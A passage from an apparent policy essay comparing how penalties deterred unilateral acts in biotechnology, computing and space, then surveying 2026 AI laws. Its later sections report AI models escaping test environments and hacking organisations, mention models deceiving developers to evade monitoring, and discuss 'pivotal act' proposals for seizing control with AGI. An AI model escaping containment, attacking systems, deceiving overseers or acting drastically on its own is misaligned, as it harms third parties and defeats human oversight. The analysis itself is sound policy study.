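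The argument depends on both how many people acted and whether the act can be undone, as a later New Zealand case shows. A winemaker hid vine cuttings from Australia in his suitcase, had a nursery graft 134 more from them and planted them all in his vineyard. The District Court of New Zealand (2024) accepted that he had risked bringing in a pest or disease that could cripple the country's wine industry. He pleaded guilty, and the judge took a fine of $45,000 as the starting point for his sentence. He was one identifiable person, his plants were all in one vineyard, and no region's farmers were protecting him.

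### Whether legalisation invited the next breach

When New Zealand moved to legalise the virus, the New Zealand Association of Scientists objected that criminals should not benefit from their crimes and that inaction made the government a party to them. The practical version of this objection is that people who see one breach forgiven will commit another. Earlier forgiveness cannot explain the first breach in any of the three countries, but later events in each could show whether people with the same means and motive would repeat it.

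New Zealand's best test of whether farmers would repeat the illegal release of 1997 came twenty years later, when officials postponed the 2017 release of K5, a new strain of the rabbit virus, for a year because of problems with the import approval. According to Rural News, the regional council managing the application warned against an illegal release. Farmers were frustrated, K5 was already being released in Australia, and they knew what had happened to the people who broke the law in 1997. No illegal release of K5 came to light, and the official one went ahead in March 2018. However, farmers had less reason to break the law than in 1997. They faced a one-year delay instead of a refusal, and Graham Sullivan, the council's biosecurity manager, said they were under less pressure.

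Another strain, RHDV2, arrived without permission. The official leading the response said in RNZ's *New calicivirus strain in NZ longer than thought* (2018) that he could not rule out that someone had brought it in deliberately. Hall, Trought and colleagues (2024), in *First Detection and Circulation of RHDV2 in New Zealand*, compared the genomes of 52 samples and concluded that the strain had probably arrived once, in the North Island, between March and November 2016. It did not match the variants found in Australia, which would have been the obvious source for a New Zealand farmer. The same variant has been found in Europe, North America and China, and the virus can travel on contaminated objects. These findings make a repeat of the 1997 smuggling less likely but do not exclude it.

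New Zealand also changed its procedure for approving control organisms. By October 1997 the agriculture ministry had decided that applicants should bear the risk of an organism failing, and that it would approve one that was reasonably certain to harm only its target. Under that policy, the main reasons for refusing the rabbit virus would no longer have applied. Parliament had meanwhile substantially raised the penalties for illegal introductions, though the Parliamentary Commissioner doubted that this would deter anyone in a similar position. The easier approvals and heavier penalties came so close together that the farmers' patience in 2017 does not show which mattered more.

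An earlier refusal suggests that compensation can also help prevent a breach. In 1987 the Commissioner's office advised against importing myxomatosis, a different rabbit disease, and farmers accepted the decision. The government partly compensated them with a programme of poisoning, fencing and pasture improvement that ran from 1989 to 1995. Te Ara's *Rabbits*, an entry in the government's online encyclopedia, puts its cost to government, councils and landowners at $28 million. By 1997 the programme had ended and farmers were paying the full cost of rabbit control, so they had much less help after the second refusal. Compensation can be expensive, but unlike a longer prison term, it reduces what people gain by breaking the rule.

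The Brazilian case gives the charge more support. After the first measure, growers had good reason to save seed despite the prohibition, because the government had just shown that it would not let a harvest go to waste. Within six months, those who had saved seed were better off than those who had obeyed. The third measure repeated the reward, and its deadline for destroying leftover stock was hard to take seriously after the government had failed to hold to two earlier limits. But growers had been planting smuggled soybeans for years before any amnesty, when they had no legal alternative, so the repeated exceptions probably helped sustain the practice rather than start it. The 2005 law then removed the reason for breaking this particular rule.

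India's herbicide-tolerant cotton is the closest example of the repeat violations that critics of legalisation predict. Farmers and seed dealers had seen officials fail to carry out a 2001 destruction order in Gujarat and approve similar hybrids from Mahyco soon afterwards. In June 2019 farmers in Maharashtra planted the unapproved cotton at a public event, which makes sense only if they expected their numbers to protect them or hoped to force a change in the law. Police opened cases against some of them. But the growers also had a strong practical motive, since weeding by hand is slow and costly, and no lawful herbicide-tolerant cotton was on sale. The failed order may have made them less afraid, but the approval of Mahyco's hybrids is harder to blame, because it rewarded a company that had waited for permission.

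## What the responses have in common, and whether they deterred

No one with the means and motive to repeat any of the thirteen acts in the table below has said that the first actor's punishment deterred them. The closest testimony comes from sellers of denial-of-service attacks, one of whom quit because the business had become risky. After six of the acts, officials made it easier to do the same kind of thing legally. Delays in the table are counted from the act unless otherwise noted.

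| Act | Rule in force | Response | Delay | Cost to the actor | Rule made afterwards | What later actors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui's edited embryos, 2018 | Ministry rules with small fines | Dismissal, prison, bans | From announcement: 2 months to dismissal, 13 to sentence | 3 years, 3 million yuan, his post | Criminal offence, 2021 | No announced birth; start-ups seek legal cover or consider lenient countries |
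| Morris worm, 1988 | Computer crime statute | Conviction, probation | About 18 months | $10,050, community service, suspension from Cornell | A response team, not a law | Others released large worms after about a decade |
| Cline's gene therapy, 1980 | Conditions on federal grants | Loss of post and a grant, prior approval of experiments | 3 months to stepping down, 18 to loss of the grant | $162,283, his division, reputation | National review of gene therapy | No known unapproved US case before 1990 |
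| Advanced Genetic Sciences' rooftop trees, 1985 | EPA permit | Fine, suspended permit | About 4 months from permit to proposed fine | Under $20,000 and a delay | No direct one | Companies applied, used unregulated methods or went abroad |
| Strobel's elms, 1987 | EPA permission | Reprimand, order to stop | Within months | The trees and, by his account, grants | No direct one | No evidence |
| Swarm's satellites, 2018 | Licence, already refused | Consent decree, supervision | 11 months | $900,000, a missed launch | Optional simpler application | No other known US launch after a refusal |
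| PGP, 1991 | Export licence, unclear online | Investigation, no charges | 4½ years to closure | Years under threat of prison | Stricter rule in 1996, relaxed in 2000 | Bernstein sought permission; Defense Distributed published |
| Defense Distributed's gun files, 2013 | Export licence, unclear online | Order to remove the files | Days | Years of litigation | New Jersey offence, 2018 | Strangers kept sharing the files |
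| Iron off Haida Gwaii, 2012 | Disposal permit, coverage disputed | Searches, long investigation | 8 months to searches | No known fine | Treaty amendment, not in force | A former director planned another release |
| Make Sunsets' balloons, 2022 | None that Mexico cited | Announcement of a ban | 9 months | A move to Nevada | Bans in three US states | The company carried on; a rival says it will wait for governments |
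| Rabbit virus, 1997 | Import refused | Road-blocks, then permission | Weeks | None known | Legalisation, easier approvals, heavier penalties | Farmers waited for the next strain |
| Smuggled soybeans, Brazil | Court block on sales | Three temporary exemptions | Years | A signed undertaking | Permanent law, 2005 | Growers saved and replanted seed |
| Navbharat's cotton, India, 2001 | No approved modified crop | Destruction order, mostly unenforced | 5 months to approval of a rival's seed | Officials pursued the seller, not growers | Approval of three rival hybrids | Farmers openly planted another unapproved cotton |

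Later actors' conduct falls into five groups, and some cases belong in more than one.

- Restraint: New Zealand farmers waited for a new strain of rabbit virus in 2017, although they had a motive, a source in Australia and full knowledge of 1997.
- Permission-seeking: W. French Anderson in gene therapy and Cathy Tie in embryo editing both knew exactly what had happened to an earlier offender, and looked for approval or a more favourable law.
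- Displacement: Make Sunsets and some biotechnology companies continued the same work in a place, or by a method, that the rule did not cover.
- Repetition: Strobel, the later worm authors and the growers in Brazil and India went ahead after an earlier breach had become public.
- No evidence: The lack of a second edited baby or refused satellite proves little, because safety problems, shortage of money or a launch broker's check could explain it.

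The clearest instance of restraint followed a case in which officials had punished nobody.

### Severity, certainty and speed

Severity has the least support as a deterrent. He Jiankui received the longest sentence, but it did not keep investors out of his field. Preventive raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times. The threat of prison also did not stop whoever smuggled the rabbit virus into New Zealand.

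Swarm's penalty also grew without any visible effect on other companies. FCC staff first recommended about half of the final $900,000, according to Pressman (2018) in *How Satellite Startup Swarm Returned to Space After an Illicit Launch*. The agency can impose far larger fines. *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* mentions fines of up to $120 million that year for automated calls with disguised numbers, but Swarm could not have paid that much.

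The certainty of a serious response fits the cases better. Pressman reports that Swarm told the FCC its lawyers had advised that it might get authorization after the launch. A company under investigation has reason to offer such an excuse, but this is the most direct evidence in any of these cases of what an actor expected from the authorities. Defense Distributed also backed down once officials addressed it by name. But certainty cannot explain why New Zealand's farmers waited in 2017, since they had learned in 1997 that nobody would be prosecuted.

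The effect of speed on deterrence is hard to judge, partly because researchers rarely include it in empirical studies, as Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023) point out in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*. The State Department acted against Defense Distributed within days, too late to keep the files from strangers. New Zealand put up road-blocks almost at once, but farmers already had the virus. A fast response clearly helps while officials can still undo an act. It is unclear whether it also deters imitators, since no case separates the effect of speed from that of other factors.

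### Licences, gatekeepers and borders

Swarm and Advanced Genetic Sciences may have behaved well after their breaches came to light because they needed the agencies' future approval. But such dependence had not prevented the breaches. Both companies already depended on the agencies they ignored, and Cline depended on the National Institutes of Health.

Funders also can't react to a breach they don't know about. Swarm had contracts from NASA, the US Navy and the National Science Foundation, which apparently did not know that the FCC had turned the company down, according to Via Satellite's *Government Agencies Need to be in Sync to Avoid Another Unauthorized Launch* (2018). Swarm received some of the money two months after the launch. Cline's funder had written the rules he broke, so it was very unlikely to miss the breach once it was public.

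Gatekeepers produced the clearest success. The launch broker Spaceflight sealed a customer's satellite in its dispenser, and the satellite stayed there, whether or not fines would have deterred the customer. But a gatekeeper who relies on the actor's own papers is easy to fool, as He Jiankui's team showed with its forged ethics certificate. Gatekeepers also cannot stop people who can act without them, as Zimmermann and the rabbit farmers did.

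The ease of moving abroad explains the Make Sunsets case well. It also fits Cline, who treated his patients abroad. Others have stayed although they could have left. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Tie's Origin Genomics testing its technology on cells in New York City. Her previous company, Manhattan Genomics, broke up in a dispute over where to operate, so the choice of country was evidently under discussion. Swarm, which wanted American customers, would have gained little by leaving.

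### A lawful route and the conviction of being right

The explanation that fits the most cases is that people follow the rules when they have a usable lawful route. Gene therapists applied to a national committee once one existed. New Zealand's farmers waited a year for a strain they could expect officials to approve. Indian farmers, who could not lawfully buy herbicide-tolerant cotton, planted it unlawfully. The exceptions suggest that a route must also be quick and offer a realistic prospect of approval. Cline and Strobel had someone to ask but thought asking took too long, and Swarm could have waited and flown larger satellites.

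However, a lawful route has to permit something, so it is little help to a government that wants to prevent the act entirely. If Congress let the Food and Drug Administration consider applications for embryo editing, fewer people might look for loopholes, but the agency might then approve an application, which opponents of heritable editing want to prevent.

Most of these actors believed they were right, but so did many people who asked permission first. Bernstein cared about publishing encryption at least as much as Zimmermann did, and spent years in court seeking permission. Anderson wanted gene therapy to succeed as much as Cline did. Conviction is therefore a poor predictor of who will break a rule. It may matter more afterwards, because someone with sympathisers can turn an official attack into publicity.

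That complicates the hope of O'Rielly and Tim Farrar, a satellite industry consultant, that Swarm's bad press would deter others. Publicity can be a strong deterrent. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers that broke its rules. A cutoff determined which cases it publicised, and Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to estimate the effect on other employers. One press release improved their compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Similar workplaces within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, according to a summary by the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy.

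Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. If so, publicity deters when the audience disapproves and can hurt the offender. Cline's colleagues met both conditions. Swarm's investors and Make Sunsets' customers could have withdrawn their money, but mostly did not disapprove.

### Evidence on companies

Research on corporate crime offers a much larger sample. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among single approaches, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of approaches consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

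The same team's earlier and more detailed review, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, gives separate figures. In studies that compared companies at one point in time, with positive numbers meaning less offending, the average effects were:

- Laws: a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance.
- Penalties: a correlation of 0.08, not significant.
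- Regulatory policy: a large difference of 0.87 standard deviations in eight comparisons between groups, but a correlation of −0.06, not significant, across eighteen other results.
- Combined approaches: a correlation of 0.11, significant, from six results.

The evidence for combined approaches is weaker than the 2016 summary suggests. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending between companies, and a comparison at one point in time cannot establish cause. Combined approaches were also the only category in which published studies reported significantly stronger deterrence than unpublished ones, so results showing weaker deterrence may be missing. Simpson and colleagues doubted that publication bias had seriously affected their findings as a whole, but called those findings inconclusive. The research organisation 3ie, which rates reviews, has high confidence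 in Simpson and colleagues' review and low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review.

A later handbook chapter with the same title, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), draws heavily on this meta-analysis. It concludes that new laws alone do not work, and that fines seem to work only briefly and only when very high. Regulatory sanctions appear to deter individuals but have "wildly inconsistent" effects on corporations. Simpson and colleagues suggest this may be partly because managers deal with regulators personally and can lose their jobs. The FCC penalized Swarm as a company, not its founders.

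The FCC combined a penalty, advance reports, an industry-wide warning and a simpler application process, which is closer to what the research supports than a prison term or a fine alone. But most of the studies concern environmental and financial offences, often by established companies that regulators can inspect repeatedly. These studies offer little guidance on a company that needs to break a rule only once.

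### Missing cases and other causes of restraint

The known cases include only acts that someone carried out and others discovered. They are all failures of deterrence, so nobody can calculate its success rate from them. If ten companies consider an unlicensed launch and fear of a fine stops nine, the public sees one launch. The public would also see one launch if only one company had considered it and the fine had stopped nobody.

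Hidden acts create the opposite error, because someone who repeats an act secretly appears to have refrained. For many ordinary crimes, researchers can survey victims to estimate how many offences the police never hear about. Simpson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for corporate crime.

Technical difficulty and lack of money also hold people back. Bootstrap Bio, one of the companies that hoped to edit embryos, closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money, according to 凤凰网. Someone who knew only that it had produced no babies might have credited He Jiankui's sentence with deterring it. With thirteen cases and eight explanations that often occur together, any ranking of the explanations is a matter of judgement.

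### Purposes other than deterrence

A sanction can be justified even if it deters nobody, because one of its purposes is to condemn the act. The Shenzhen court declared that He Jiankui and his colleagues had gone beyond the "bottom lines" of research and medical ethics, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case*. That made the state's disapproval clear to patients and scientists. As Lei and Qiu complained, the formal charge of practising medicine without a licence expressed that disapproval badly.

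Punishment can also reassure people who followed the rules. After Swarm's launch, Katherine Monson of the ground-station company KSAT worried that open disobedience would make the whole industry lose the FCC's support, according to The Space Review. A visible penalty may have reduced that risk. The FCC's enforcement chief, Rosemary Harold, said when announcing the penalty that licensing protected other operators from interference and collisions, as quoted in ARRL's *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case* (2019). Florida's felony law may also reassure residents who fear chemtrails, but it burdens university researchers.

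Fairness is another reason to impose a penalty. In Brazil, a charge on the replanted soybeans could have reduced the advantage that growers who saved seed unlawfully had over those who obeyed the law, even if it persuaded nobody to stop planting.

Finally, a sanction can make it physically or legally difficult to repeat the act. When prison does this by isolating an offender, Nagin calls it incapacitation and distinguishes it from deterrence because it does not depend on fear. China's lifetime ban on He Jiankui's fertility work has a similar effect without confining him. The requirement that the National Institutes of Health approve each of Cline's experiments on people in advance also had this effect.

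## Penalties that AI developers face in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Neither company appears to have intended an attack, so both episodes resemble Robert Morris's worm more than Swarm's launch.

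Europe and California already had laws written for the developers of such models. These laws mainly require companies to assess risks, publish safety plans and report accidents. None makes building a dangerous model an offence in itself.

| Law | Conduct covered | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Breaking the rules, withholding information or access, ignoring a required measure | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Requests for information; no known fine |
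| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or report, making false safety statements, breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Failing to publish or report, making false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | None; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

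### European fines and the summer's breaches

The EU's AI Act places duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Suppliers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The penalty clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, covers negligent as well as intentional breaches. As in Morris's case, the authorities need not prove an intent to cause harm. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

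The Commission has stronger powers than fines. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Losing the European market could cost a large developer far more than 3% of its turnover. But a recall works only while the developer controls the model. If a company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, other people can keep using it, as they kept using PGP.

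The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, as 高 explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face before that date. If the Commission fined OpenAI for the breach itself, the company could argue that the penalty was retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined OpenAI for failures that continued after 2 August, or for bad answers to its questions.

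The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the breaches, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the two companies' replies.

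The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research. Both breaches happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Act would be weakest during testing, when developers know least about what a new model can do.

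Detecting incidents is also a problem. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size will depend heavily on what developers choose to report, so the power to fine them for incomplete or misleading answers may matter more than the size of the fine.

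### California's reporting law and its lawsuit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for handling catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

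A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and mostly requires that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has come about. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it does not have to report a hack that injured nobody.

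The penalty clause applies only to "a large frontier developer", according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). A start-up with little revenue that used investors' money to train an equally powerful model would still have to report incidents but would not face this penalty. Swarm was also an investor-funded start-up with little revenue when it launched its satellites.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

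In the lawsuit, Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, so Bonta is partly applying existing law to a new technique, as the Shenzhen court did with He Jiankui. The doctrine has an advantage over SB 53 because a court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to stop it. The federal law used against Morris would be harder to use, since it requires intentional access to a computer and OpenAI can say it never meant its models to leave the test.

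### New York and the federal challenge

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The closest either state came to banning a dangerous act was a provision in the New York legislature's version that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed it.

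The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. The order cannot itself override a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop an earlier proposal for a ten-year pause on state enforcement. California still sued OpenAI eleven months after the order, but the threat of a federal challenge gives developers reason to think that state penalties may not last.

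Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that, in place of state rules, Trump has set out a framework under which companies regulate their own safety. Duball also notes reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

### The fines against a developer's revenue

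CNBC reported that OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13.1 billion. If the Commission used that year's turnover, the largest European fine would be

0.03 × $13.1 billion = $393 million,

or about 11 days' revenue. OpenAI earned roughly $1.5 million an hour, so the maximum for one violation of SB 53 was worth about 40 minutes. California would have to prove 393 separate violations to match the European figure. The $1 million cap is also close to what Swarm, a far smaller company, paid.

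If OpenAI put the chance of the largest European fine at 20%, the expected penalty in Becker's condition would be about $79 million. A product that raised the company's revenue by 1% for a year would bring in $131 million before costs. The fine could therefore deter a careless shortcut with a modest payoff, but it is unlikely to deter a step that the company expects to put it ahead of every rival.

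California considered much larger penalties. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. A penalty based on computing costs also applies to a start-up with no revenue, although the start-up may have spent the money by the time a court orders it to pay.

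### What the laws leave lawful

SB 53 lets a developer choose the commitments in its own framework, then makes them enforceable. A developer may release a model it considers risky, which a ban could prohibit, if it describes the risk honestly, makes the required reports and follows its framework. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a reason within 30 days.

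The AI Act goes further by requiring suppliers of the most advanced models to reduce large risks and letting the Commission order them to take particular measures. Its bans, however, cover uses of AI such as harmful manipulation and unfair scoring of people, not models that improve themselves or that their developers can no longer control. Fines for banned uses can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

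Reporting duties still have some value as a deterrent, because a company that must disclose an accident cannot count on nobody noticing, as Swarm may have done. The duties also let officials learn of a danger while there may be time to act, which a penalty imposed a year later does not.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

A regulator can impose a fine without being able to collect it. Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them, and sold police forces a tool to search them. European data protection authorities found that this broke privacy law.

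| Authority | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring its order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

EU regulators have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, and no public record shows that the company has paid any of it. Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal overturned that decision in 2023 and a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The Dutch authority had noticed that earlier fines did not change the company's behaviour, and said it would look into holding the directors personally liable.

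Penalties against Clearview could not be collected in Europe because its assets were elsewhere, but a case in an American court got further. People whose faces the company had collected sued under several state laws, including an Illinois statute on biometric data. Clearview had too few assets to make a large payment, so the settlement approved in March 2025 gave them a claim to 23% of the company's value. Their lawyers estimated that this claim was worth about $52 million.

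OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to punish than Clearview because they want to keep selling to European customers. The Clearview case is a better guide to a developer that needs nothing from Europe, such as a small foreign company that publishes a model's weights and has no further involvement with it.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Weeks earlier, the European Commission had fined X €120 million for unrelated breaches, including misleading verification badges, but the fine evidently did not make the company cautious about Grok.

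Countries that blocked Grok acted fastest. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January 2026, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines soon after. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. All three countries had lifted their blocks by early February, after the company promised safeguards. The blocks were not the only pressure on the company, since Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation on 12 January and California's attorney general opened one on the 14th. The safeguards were also incomplete, as Reuters journalists still obtained sexualised images in later tests.

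Later in January, the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February, French police searched X's offices in Paris and Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry. These proceedings move slowly. In August, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Commission had opened its investigation but mentioned no decision.

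New rules came before any European decision. In 2025 Britain passed a law making it an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, and brought it into force in February 2026. That offence applies to the person who asks for the image. The EU instead amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the images spread.

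Grok was an unusually easy case for a government because X could switch the feature off, the harm was obvious, and blocking it immediately lost the company users. A block would have much less effect on a model that runs on its developer's own computers and has no public users.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI, broadly meaning systems far more capable than people, and systems with any listed "precursor" trait. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

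*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would reach far beyond superintelligence. On that reading, it threatens criminal punishment, which neither SB 53 nor the European fines do. The objection concerns the precursor traits, because if models already on sale have them, ordinary companies would break the law by continuing their business. The ex post facto clause would protect these companies from punishment for building those models before the law passed, but not for running them afterwards.

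Sanders and Casar have reason to draw the line early, because a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would punish an act that may be impossible to undo, perhaps when no authority could still enforce it. But it is hard to choose traits that appear early enough to give warning without also covering harmless software. Florida's ban on geoengineering draws such a line too broadly, and it threatens scientists who release a few grams of gas.

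In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Like China's law on implanting edited embryos, it would target a specific act, but the boundary would be harder to police because developers already use AI for much of their programming and research. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again urged a broader pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

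## How unilateral AI action could be deterred

Most AI laws in force depend on a regulator or court being able to act against a developer after a breach. That may not be possible after a unilateral AI action, a drastic and hard-to-reverse step that one developer or state takes in building or using AI without the consent of others it affects. For example, a company might let AI systems design their own successors with little supervision, or a government might use a powerful model to disable a rival's weapons.

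### Pivotal acts

Some people think such an act may be necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless somebody prevents it, calls it a "pivotal act" in *AGI Ruin*. He assumes that several developers will eventually be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches skilled people at most intellectual tasks, and that a badly controlled one would destroy the world. He estimates that five more actors would gain that destructive ability within two years of the first. In his view, the first developer with an AGI it can control must therefore use it for one large task that stops everyone else. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power the task would take. He also argues that no weak, safe version exists, because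 a system able to stop every other developer is dangerous.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that the leading company should not plan to shut down other AGI projects by hacking them, destroying their hardware or threatening them. He agrees that unsafe AGI could cause extinction and that somebody would probably build it if the world let every project continue. But he argues that a company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world. Its rivals hear of the plan when staff change jobs, fear for their own safety and take more risks to build AGI first. If Critch is right, the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out, so a penalty for the act alone would come too late to prevent that harm.

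In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests spreading the change over many institutions. For example, several states and companies could each build part of a network that detects runaway AI systems and disables their hardware. Yudkowsky replied that someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and use force against countries that refused, and that the idea sounded less frightening only because it was vague. A commenter on Critch's first essay objected that Critch had not shown that acting alone would be harder than getting the major governments to act together. The point is fair, and it helps explain why someone who distrusts governments might still prefer to act alone.

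### When success puts the actor beyond punishment

Punishment afterwards could fail to deter an actor who uses AI unilaterally. If the act succeeds, the actor may control systems that no court or army can overcome. If it fails, the harm may be greater than the actor could compensate for with everything they own. The actor may also believe that the act will save billions of lives, and be willing to go to prison for it.

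Becker's condition, p × f > G, assumes that an authority can punish a successful offender. Suppose instead that it can punish only a failed one. Let s be the probability that the act succeeds, G the actor's gain if it does, p the chance of punishment after a failure, and F the penalty. On average the act is worth sG − (1 − s)pF to the actor, so punishment deters someone indifferent to risk only if

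(1 − s) × p × F > s × G.

The table shows the penalty that F must exceed when G is 100.

| Chance of success (s) | Even chance of punishment after failure (p = 0.5) | Certain punishment after failure (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 86 | 43 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 1,800 | 900 |

Halving the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts the penalty needed to deter the act from 300 to about 86, while doubling the chance of punishment from 0.5 to 1 cuts it only to 150. Lowering the chance of success also makes some attempts fail, even if it deters nobody.

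The penalty needed to deter an actor grows without limit as its chance of success approaches certainty, but the actor can lose only what it has. If a company owns assets worth 50 and has a 50% chance of being fined, the threat deters it only if its chance of success is below 20%.

Deterrence depends on the actor's own estimates of s and G. The unilateralist's curse implies that whoever goes ahead has probably overestimated both. A developer who believes s is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will ignore any penalty below 1,800. If the actor measures G in lives saved, no realistic fine or prison term will outweigh it.

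### Offences for preparatory steps, and training licences

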